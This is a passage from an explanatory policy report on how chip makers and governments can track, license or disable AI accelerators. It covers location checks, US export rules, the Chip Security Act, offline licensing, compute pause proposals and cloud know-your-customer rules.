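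Using a front company to pass requests on to China also fails because of the delay. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a message sent by fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds to get there and back.

Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer. This suggests that existing chips can support the method, but a real system would also have to withstand owners who try to cheat. Nvidia has developed its own version. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said that it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and servers run by Nvidia, TRT World reported. The company planned to start with Blackwell and was looking at ways to support Hopper and Ampere. It has not said whether neoclouds will have to use the feature.

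The method works only if the chip's private key stays secret. With a stolen key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer on time for a chip in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key, and they propose identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead.

### What location checks cost

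Delay checks are cheap compared with the chips. IAPS estimated that a version using only software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The $1 million estimate can't include all those servers, and Transformer applies it only to the firmware update. Using existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might cost less. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 20 B300 racks at the international price.

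The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found delay checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, and concluded that the best system would probably combine delay checks with a small number of inspections. A landmark can check the same chip every day at almost no extra cost, while an inspector has to travel to the site and can usually confirm only what was there that day.

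Inspections can still catch things that delay checks miss. An inspector could discover that a computer with stolen keys was answering the checks in place of chips that weren't there, or ask to see the chips that had supposedly broken. Conversely, a dummy server might fool an inspector who only counted machines, but it couldn't sign a landmark's message without a chip's key. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require location checks. Nvidia has resisted endorsing it, partly because foreign customers might fear backdoors.

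### Counting Megaspeed's chips

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows why Nvidia's statements about where its chips are may not be conclusive. Shortly before Bloomberg reported the condition on partner status, Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia GPUs and "counted every one". Megaspeed is under investigation in the US, and in Singapore over suspected diversion, but denies any wrongdoing. C4ADS mapped the ownership structure behind $4.6 billion of chip imports, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Megaspeed's.

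Showing that none of Megaspeed's chips were missing would be a big job. At roughly half a million dollars for an eight-chip server, $4.6 billion would buy more than 70,000 chips, though the actual number depends on which models Megaspeed bought and what it paid. Nvidia would have to match the serial numbers at every site with its own sales records and those of server builders such as GIGABYTE. It would also have to check the sites at nearly the same time, because Megaspeed could otherwise in principle move chips between sites and have them counted twice. In his quoted remarks, Huang doesn't say when or how Nvidia did the count.

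A correct count of chips can also go out of date. In April 2026, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to power tens of thousands of accelerators, to another cloud provider. If Megaspeed had chips there, it would have had to move them, perhaps lawfully, and an earlier count would no longer show where they were.

On 30 November GIGABYTE said that the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If both reports are correct, the servers later left Malaysia. Bloomberg linked the Shanghai data centre to Megaspeed, but the newspaper's account of GIGABYTE's statement doesn't name the Malaysian customer, so it doesn't prove that Nvidia miscounted Megaspeed's chips.

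Nvidia also has an interest in the answer, because missing chips would raise questions about its sales. An independent auditor could choose when to check, send its own messages to the chips and compare their replies with the shipping records. Fleet Intelligence could provide some of this evidence for Blackwell chips, but Nvidia owns the attestation service. To check Nvidia's count independently, BIS would need its own landmark servers and a list of chips that it had verified with the server builders.

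## What can governments require chip makers to do?

A government can forbid a chip maker to support certain chips, require it to monitor where chips are and who uses them, or require it to build in a lock that can stop them from working. US law already forbids companies to service chips they know were diverted. In 2026 BIS also made sellers find out much more about their customers, and by early December Congress was close to making them track the chips as well. No government appears to require a lock on AI accelerators, though a US congressman plans to propose such a requirement.

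### Service for chips already abroad

US export rules still apply to a chip after it is sold. They cover an H100 even though TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and even after it is built into a foreign-made server, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They therefore apply to an H100 in a Shenzhen data centre, although American officials can't easily enforce them there.

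General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *Part 736*, is the rule that bears most directly on service. Anyone who knows that a violation of the export regulations has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with an item may not buy, sell, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" it. This plainly covers repairs, and probably covers technical help too, since the text doesn't limit service to physical work. None of BIS's licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying, applies here. Nvidia would therefore need specific permission to repair an H100 that it knew smugglers had taken to China, even for free.

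The ban applies only if a company knows of a violation, which under BIS's definition includes being aware of a high probability of one. Officials can infer this awareness if the company deliberately disregards the facts. If a front company in Malaysia reports a fault in a chip that is really in China, Nvidia probably breaks no law by helping, provided it has no reason to doubt the company's account. Its legal position would be much weaker if its engineers ignored a Chinese internet address in the diagnostic data. But Prohibition Ten does not require Nvidia to search for diverted chips, report them or switch them off.

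Some restricted chips reached China lawfully, such as the A100s that Nvidia delivered before the ban of September 2022, so Prohibition Ten doesn't stop Nvidia from helping their owners. Nvidia would still need an export licence to send a replacement A100, because that is a new export of a controlled product. It might also need one to share technical information that BIS controls, but not to give advice taken from a public manual.

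BIS is stricter about military intelligence. Under General Prohibition Seven, Americans need a licence to perform any service that they know will support a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or several other countries. The rule applies even to products that US export controls don't otherwise cover, so an American engineer would need a licence to help such a user run Chinese-made chips.

The Shenzhen repair firms presumably break Prohibition Ten whenever they knowingly fix a smuggled H100. But Chinese law allows their business, and an American penalty would do them little harm unless they needed American suppliers or banks.

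### Drivers that anyone can download

A driver on a public website is a harder case, because Nvidia often doesn't know who is downloading it. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from a US national laboratory, explains that software falls outside the export regulations if its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The regulations on eCFR, the government's online edition, list posting it on a public website as one way to do this. Published software that performs encryption has to meet further conditions, which could matter for the confidential-computing functions in Nvidia's driver.

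The kernel part of Nvidia's driver seems to meet the general condition, because anyone may copy its source code. The closed part may not, because anyone can download it but Nvidia limits who may redistribute it, which is a restriction on dissemination if the condition is read strictly. However, BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps posted online as a common example of publicly available software, and the owners of many free apps also forbid users to redistribute them. BIS may therefore read the condition loosely, but it does not appear to have ruled publicly on Nvidia's driver.

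Even if the regulations cover the closed driver, Nvidia may not need an export licence to supply it. That depends on how BIS classifies the software, where it is going and who will use it. One licence exception covers bug fixes, mass-market programs and the software needed to operate a product, according to Casemine's *15 CFR 740.13* (2016). Bug fixes qualify only if the customer received the original software lawfully and the update adds no new capabilities. Nvidia also can't use the exception to avoid Prohibition Ten.

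Nvidia therefore probably doesn't break the law when an unknown holder of diverted chips downloads a driver from its public website. Sending the same file to someone it knew had diverted chips, with advice on installing it, would be much riskier legally. The US government could order Nvidia to check every customer's identity before a download. The driver would then clearly no longer be public, which would give BIS a stronger claim to regulate each delivery. But BIS couldn't recall the copies people already have, or easily stop them from sharing those copies.

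Governments can more easily control software that needs a key. In December 2024, BIS clarified that it controls certain keys in the same way as the hardware or software they unlock, including keys that renew an existing permission, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). If accelerators needed regularly renewed keys to run, the maker might need an export licence to send a new key to a chip in China, and BIS could stop the chip from running by refusing that licence. BIS cannot stop an H100 with an ordinary driver this way, because the chip needs no key.

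### What a seller must learn before selling to China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its controls on some chip sales to China but asked for much more information in return. It had normally refused export licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips no more powerful than roughly an H200, provided the exporter ships them from the United States to a user in China or Macau. According to Pillsbury (2026), President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the US government would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee.

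The exporter has to find out who will use the chips, including people who rent them over the internet. It must give BIS a list of intended remote customers that are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is. It must also get a description of how the buyer checks its own customers, describe the physical security at the site, and confirm that the chips aren't for military use.

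Some conditions cover the AI models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that the buyer won't transfer these models' weights to any undisclosed user unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone who has them can run the model on other chips.

BIS also caps the total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipments to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed.

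The rule gives BIS a detailed description of a customer before the sale, but it doesn't require the chips to report anything afterwards. BIS may check the exporter's statements by any method it considers appropriate. If BIS writes a promise into the export licence, breaking that promise violates General Prohibition Nine. General Prohibition Ten would then prohibit Nvidia from knowingly servicing the chips involved.

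The rule has had little chance to work so far. Nvidia said in its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling H200s under these export licences, according to Eastland's December 2026 Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

### What a seller must learn about cloud companies

The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns Chinese companies that use chips in other countries. A seller needs an export licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States will give such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from every other country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

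The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each calculation. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among them.

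BIS's limit is on the amount of computing rented to a Chinese company, whereas the 51% rule that Nvidia has reportedly given its cloud customers is on the share of their business that is with non-Chinese customers. A neocloud in Japan with 100,000 H100s would exceed BIS's limit by renting 1,000 of them, or 1%, to a Chinese company. A neocloud with 1,400 H100s could rent 700 to the same company and stay under BIS's limit, but it would break Nvidia's rule because only half of its business would be with non-Chinese customers.

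To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the seller has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the seller must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to The National Law Review. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it more strongly, saying that BIS will then presume the seller knew. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says suppliers may even need to identify their customers' customers, because the rule also covers computing power that a Chinese company gets through an intermediary.

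The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, and the original seller must have warned it of this requirement. BIS has not ordered the seller to monitor the chips after delivery. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the control also covers software and technology associated with the chips. A maker that knew a data centre was over the limit might therefore need permission to send it controlled software as well as new chips.

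Sellers now also need an export licence for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. These must list the companies involved, the final destination, the product, the quantity and the date, but they don't have to include serial numbers. BIS could therefore learn that 5,000 accelerators went to Malaysia without being able to identify the individual units.

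Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence to keep serving those customers. BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It previously advised that the export regulations didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this power, which suggests it once doubted that it already had it. BIS can reply that the new rule controls the chips and how people use them, rather than the renting itself.

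BIS now claims that an October 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips to third countries so that Chinese companies could rent them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If a court agreed, some cloud companies would have unknowingly obtained chips in breach of the rules for three years. Prohibition Ten might then restrict Nvidia's support for those chips, even though they never went to China.

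### The Chip Security Act

None of these rules requires chips to have a way of verifying their location. The proposed Chip Security Act would come closest. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main duty in the committee's version of the Act. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable with the techniques available at enactment. A chip already installed abroad would not need one unless it was later moved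 or transferred.

The mechanism can be outside the chip, because the committee's definition covers physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site as well as software, firmware and hardware. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and signal-based location checks as permitted methods. A declaration might suit an air-gapped data centre run by an American company, but it would be much weaker evidence from a company that wanted to resell its chips.

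The Commerce Department would decide which method to require, so the Act could be strict or lenient. Officials might accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, even though owners choose the location recorded for each server, or they might require signed replies to trusted landmarks. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A company that knew when the auditors were coming could move its chips or bring in borrowed ones beforehand.

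Makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If Nvidia refused a repair because of such a suspicion, it would have to report it.

The Chip Security Act would not require kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an AI safety group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying the Act should not be read to require anything that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.) The group says the bill explicitly forbids these mechanisms, but the quoted clause only means the Act doesn't require them. It would not stop a maker from adding a kill switch voluntarily, or the government from seeking one under another law.

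The bill's deadlines have become longer and its requirements more flexible as it has moved through Congress. Rehman notes that the 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to introduce location checks, compared with a year in the committee's version. In December, Eastland described the version for the defence bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The semiconductor industry's trade association had said the tracking requirements might be infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them.

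The full House had not voted on the bill separately. Its supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July it was due to join two other chip bills in an amendment to the Senate's version, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that all three were in that version by November, though the Trump administration hadn't endorsed them. On 3 December the last senator whose approval the bills needed agreed to include them in the final text.

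As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Negotiators hadn't published the final defence bill, and Congress still had to pass it. Congress probably will, since it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions on remote access, which might settle the doubts about BIS's power to make its November rule.

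The third, the MATCH Act, deals with ASML's business rather than Nvidia's, but it is the clearest attempt in Congress to use service withdrawal. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from sending staff to maintain restricted machines already in China. Eastland reported that the softened version would let them continue only with US permission. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then impose the controls on foreign companies themselves.

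### Proposals for a compulsory lock

BIS could probably require some kinds of lock under existing law. It can attach conditions to an export licence, and a company that breaks them commits a violation. It could therefore approve sales to certain countries only if the chips had a particular feature. This power wouldn't apply to chips sold within the United States, or to exports that need no licence.

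The Commerce Department considered something similar in early 2026. The Reuters journalists Alper and Nellis saw a draft rule under which even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed an export licence. The seller could avoid the licence requirement if it monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to run software that prevented the chips from being linked into a larger cluster. Foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, and US officials might have visited installations of up to 200,000. For larger installations, the United States was considering asking the foreign government for security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

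The exemption for small installations would have used both monitoring and a lock. The lock, a limit on linking chips, would have made it harder for someone to buy 20 small installations and combine them to train a large model. But a software lock on the buyer's own computers would have been vulnerable to the same tampering as Nvidia's mining limiter, and a smuggler could have deleted it.

The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said discussions of the draft had been preliminary. The November rule does not include the draft's software condition.

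Foster wants to go further than either the draft rule or the Chip Security Act. According to the news site Infobae, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a diverted chip by refusing to renew its licence, whereas the Chip Security Act would only help to find it.

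Foster has not yet said publicly who would issue the licences, how often chips would need new ones, or whether chips that never connect to an outside network would need them. If those chips were exempt, operators could avoid the requirement by keeping a cluster air-gapped. Offline licensing could prevent this, because even an air-gapped chip would stop without a fresh licence, but makers would have to build it into the chips before selling them. The bill might get a hearing because Foster's party won control of Congress in November 2026, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

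### Limits in Europe and China

A chip is also subject to the law of the country it is in. The EU does not specifically ban remote disabling or foreign monitoring of accelerators, but a 2013 directive requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally and seriously interrupt a computer system "without right". A maker that switched off a customer's chips would therefore want clear permission in its contract or a legal order that European courts recognised, because an American order alone might not be enough.

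Europe's Cyber Resilience Act will also limit when chip makers can withdraw services. It applies in full from December 2027, and manufacturers will normally have to provide security updates for at least five years for digital products they sell in the EU. If the US government told Nvidia to stop supporting a Chinese-owned data centre in Germany, Nvidia might have to break either American or European law. It could avoid the conflict by publishing its security fixes for everyone, but the data centre could then use them too, which would weaken the cut-off.

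The EU restricts foreign monitoring mainly through its Data Act, which requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would conflict with European or national law. A European neocloud would have to consider this before opening its Fleet Intelligence records to BIS. Records that revealed its customers' activities could raise more problems than a list of its own chips, which may raise few. Another EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it doesn't cover chip controls.

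China has stronger legal defences. Under its Data Security Law, companies need official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies, which could prevent a BIS audit there. Its 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. China also requires suppliers of network products to provide security maintenance for the period they agreed with the customer. These laws could help the lawful owner of an A100, but would be much less useful to someone who bought a smuggled H100 and has no contract with Nvidia.

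China can also refuse to buy chips with American controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Alper and Nellis reported that by March 2026 American security requirements had delayed shipments of H200s and might persuade China not to complete the purchases. If Congress makes tracking compulsory, China could forbid its companies to buy chips that have it, but this would not help the US find chips already smuggled into China.

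Other governments may want some of the same information as the US government. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. A host government can demand this under its own law and send inspectors without Nvidia's help. If Malaysia shared the results with BIS, investigators could compare its chip records with Nvidia's reported sales there.

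## What could these levers contribute to the governance of AI?

Supporters of these levers begin by noting that few companies supply advanced accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues point out that people can copy algorithms and data and send them anywhere, but a company that wants to train a large model also needs chips, which it can't copy. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies TSMC with its most advanced machines. A government that can give orders to one of these companies can reach thousands of data centres, including many it can't regulate directly.

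Rules for these chips could also leave almost all other computing unaffected, because fewer than one chip in 400,000 in 2023 was a high-end AI chip for data centres. O'Gara and colleagues want governments to concentrate on the few companies at the frontier of AI development, which may use more than 100,000 H100s to train a model, rather than on start-ups and academic researchers. But a university's H100 is the same product as a frontier developer's, so whoever applies the lever has to know who owns which chips.

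### Exports that governments would otherwise refuse

Supporters also argue that control after the sale could lead to more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill, argues that foreign buyers may turn to Chinese chips if BIS restricts exports broadly, but that smugglers will divert more chips if it approves more exports. It argues that with reliable location checks, BIS could approve more sales and focus its investigators on missing chips.

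If BIS were willing to tolerate the diversion of 1,000 accelerators a year from a particular country, it could approve exports of 10,000 a year when smugglers divert one chip in ten. If location checks cut that rate to one in a hundred, it could approve 100,000. Nobody has yet measured how much such checks reduce diversion, so the size of this benefit is a guess.

Some sellers would welcome the bargain. International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, has customers there who passed its background checks but now face additional compliance requirements under BIS's November rule. Its head of sales, Richard Rudometkin, says in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help get sales approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". It is still unclear whether BIS would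 take such a promise into account.

Petrie suggests that operating licences might even let makers sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. But O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls, and would probably still want several layers of defence. They find it more plausible that governments would refrain from extending controls to further countries, as BIS did with Malaysia and four others in November.

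Not all supporters of location checks want more exports. Dorsey (2026), a former analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues in the commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* for location checks on top of strict export controls, because she says American companies shouldn't sell their best technology to hostile countries at all. Congress seems closer to her view on China, since it plans to pass the Chip Security Act together with a ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips there.

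### Enforcing export controls

Export enforcement is the use closest to current practice. It needs a way to check where chips are and a maker that can refuse further orders. The authority has to know which chips each buyer received and whether they are still where they should be, but not what they are computing. Dorsey argues that this protects privacy, because a delay check can confirm a chip's location without sending any of the customer's data. That protection doesn't extend to BIS's limit on how much computing power Chinese companies may rent abroad, because BIS needs to know who a data centre's customers are to enforce it.

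Today's chips are probably good enough for verifying location, since researchers have already run delay checks on H100s. The weak point is the software that Nvidia is making compulsory, because it lets owners choose the location recorded for each server.

Even a perfect location check would only show BIS which buyer to investigate. BIS could stop the diverted chip from running only if the chip needed an operating licence that BIS could refuse to renew.

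### Making stolen chips worthless

Theft is easier to deal with than diversion because the victim wants the authorities to know. A company that loses 50 accelerators from a warehouse can report their serial numbers the same day, whereas a distributor who resells chips illegally will try to hide it. Apple already relies on owners' cooperation to discourage phone theft. If an owner has turned on Activation Lock, a thief can't set up the phone again without the owner's password.

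An H100 has no such protection. A thief can put it into another server and run it with a driver from Nvidia's public website. Nvidia could refuse to repair it, but buyers in China's grey market pay high prices for chips without the maker's support.

Offline licensing would make theft much less profitable, because a chip would stop after a set amount of work unless it received a new operating licence issued for that chip alone. To cut off a stolen chip, the issuer would need to know only the chip's identity and that someone had stolen it. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power, which would happen when a thief unplugged the server to take it. The chip might still hold spare licences, which Petrie recommends storing on it to prevent interruptions for lawful owners, but an owner worried about theft could keep most of them elsewhere.

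A stolen chip would still have value for its memory and other parts, and a skilled gang might break the lock. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has the necessary security features, but he isn't sure it has enough protected memory left to record which licences it has used. The chip would need that record to stop its owner from using the same licence twice. No chip maker is known to offer this licensing firmware. Owners might want it to protect their property, but they would have to trust the licence issuer not to cut them off.

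### Halting large training runs

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Most of them are independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. They believe the most powerful models could cause catastrophic harm, including a permanent loss of human control.

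They set the limit in terms of computation because an authority can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. Tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. But developers keep learning to get the same results from less computation, so the authority would have to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches the best earlier results with fewer resources.

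Chip makers' current levers are too slow for an emergency. Refusing repairs or new orders doesn't stop a training run already under way, and going to court over a software licence could take longer than the run. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore rely mainly on features that chips don't yet have. The table shows their ratings for three of these features. The ratings draw on earlier research.

| Mechanism | How it would stop a large run | Time needed to develop it | Resistance to tampering | Main weakness |
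|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | The authority withholds new operating licences | Within a year | Low | Owners might forge licences |
| Limits on linking chips | Each chip can exchange data quickly with only a fixed number of others | Less than a year | Medium | Developers can train across several clusters |
| Computation caps in hardware | The chip halts when it reaches its limit | Several years | High | Developers can split one run into many smaller ones |

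The one-year estimate for offline licensing comes from Petrie's 2024 paper. More than two years later, offline licensing is still only a proposal, but the estimate was about the engineering work, so the delay doesn't prove it wrong. Perhaps no maker wanted to build the system and no government required one to.

Limits on linking chips look less promising than they once did. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which models trained with about a hundredth of the usual communication between groups of chips performed about as well. If this works for the largest models, a developer could obey a limit on cluster size and still train one model across many clusters.

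With offline licensing, how quickly an authority can halt a training run depends on how much work each licence allows. Petrie's example licence permits 10^15 clock cycles, which an H100 running at 1.8 billion cycles a second would use up in a little over six days. Regulators often propose closer scrutiny of any training run above 10^25 operations. If 100,000 H100s each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach that threshold in about three days, before their licences expired. They would need about a month to reach 10^26, so an authority could stop the larger run partway by refusing to issue new licences.

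Shorter licences would allow a faster halt, but the chip has to keep a record of the licences it has used. Petrie thinks the best place for this record may be the fuses that also protect against firmware rollback, but these may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip had 100 spare bits and each licence used one, the licences would have to last 18 days on average to cover five years. A chip could avoid this limit by sending the authority a fresh request each time and waiting for a signed reply, but that would make the system more complicated.

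Developers might also save up licences if they expected a halt. To prevent this, Petrie proposes giving each chip new licences only after proof that it has used its old ones.

An authority wouldn't need to know anything about the owners of chips to stop all of them, but doing so would also stop the chips used by hospitals, weather services and others with no part in the emergency. To stop only the largest training runs, it would need to know which chips were working together and for whom. A register of chip owners would help identify developers that have their own data centres, but for rented chips it would show only the name of the cloud company.

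Most accelerators already in use would be outside the system unless their owners installed new firmware. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest denying firmware updates, cloud services, electricity and internet connections to operators who don't comply. Denying updates would take effect slowly, if at all, but cutting off electricity would stop a large cluster as soon as its backup power ran out. The local electricity company could do this without help from the chip maker.

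### Verifying an agreement between states

If two rival countries agreed to limit AI training, each might suspect the other of cheating and break the agreement to avoid falling behind. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable evidence of compliance would reduce this pressure. Countries could get this evidence from attestation and from meters that record how much computation a chip does, without giving anyone the power to switch the chips off. Each country would need to know how many accelerators the other had and how much training those chips had done, and would want to keep its own models and data secret.

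Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the most ambitious design, which comes from Petrie and three other researchers. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that supervised it. Whenever the chip passed on a result, the processor would attach a signed receipt recording how much computation had gone into it. An inspector could trace the receipts from a finished model back to the random numbers its training started from, and add up the computation used.

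Existing accelerators can't do this. An H100 can prove its identity and which firmware it runs, but not which model it helped train. O'Gara and colleagues say that the H100 can encrypt its traffic with the host computer but would probably need more circuits to encrypt its fast links to other GPUs. Inspectors could use those encrypted links to confirm how many chips were connected. The sealed boxes would take several years of research, and nobody knows when they might be ready.

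Receipts would also cover only the chips that both sides knew about. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the smuggled computing power in China is large enough to hide 13 clusters of 100,000 H100s. China also has its own chip makers, such as Huawei, so an agreement would need their cooperation as well as Nvidia's. Each country would then have to trust chips designed in the other. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the designs of the supervising processor and its box to be public so that anyone can examine them, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips in use matched the published designs.

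Arms-control treaties rely on several kinds of evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses inspections, cameras and records of each country's material. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, a member state can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow the same for data centres. Inspectors could count machines and measure a site's electricity use without special chips. Chip makers could help now by providing sales records, which would show roughly how many accelerators inspectors should expect to find. But finding a violation doesn't end it, as North Korea showed when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

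### Control through cloud companies

When a developer rents accelerators, the cloud company knows which account is using them, how many it has and for how long. It can end access immediately by closing the account, without a lock in the chip. A chip maker that has sold the same accelerators usually can't see any of this or stop the chips from running.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want cloud companies to follow "know your customer" rules like those for banks. Before renting out more than a set amount of computing power, a company would have to verify the customer's identity and ask what the project was for. It would also have to keep records of use, report anything suspicious and refuse customers it couldn't verify. The US Commerce Department has proposed similar checks on foreign customers under a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks.

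Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that governments can enforce such rules, citing the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. But the threat of heavy penalties did not stop a large bank from neglecting its checks, and a small neocloud that depends on one big customer might be tempted to neglect its own.

Each cloud company also sees only what a customer rents from it. If the checks began at 1,000 accelerators, a developer could rent 900 from each of twelve companies and get 10,800 without being checked. Only an authority that collected records from all twelve would notice. Confidential computing can hide what a customer is running, and a developer that owns its data centres doesn't need a cloud company.

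A chip maker can put pressure on cloud companies in countries where the US government can't regulate them directly, because it controls their supply of chips. The cloud companies can then act against individual customers. BIS's November rule already works partly this way, by making sellers keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers.

### Google's chips leave its own cloud

A maker that rented out its accelerators instead of selling them would have both kinds of control. Google was long the best example. It has developed its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), since 2013, but outside customers could use them only through its cloud service. Google owned every TPU, installed its software, knew which customer was using it and could end that customer's access at once. Customers could still misuse the TPUs they rented, but they couldn't smuggle them because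 they never had physical possession of them.

Google gave up this arrangement in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said it began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. The AI developer Anthropic is one of the buyers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports deliveries to Meta. Google also supplies TPUs through a joint cloud venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

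In October, Google's parent company announced that Oracle would offer TPUs too. *Google* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, cited CNBC in calling this the first time customers would have access to TPUs outside Google's infrastructure. But the same article says Google had opened TPUs to outside data centres months earlier, so CNBC may have meant that this was the first time customers could rent TPUs from a rival cloud company.

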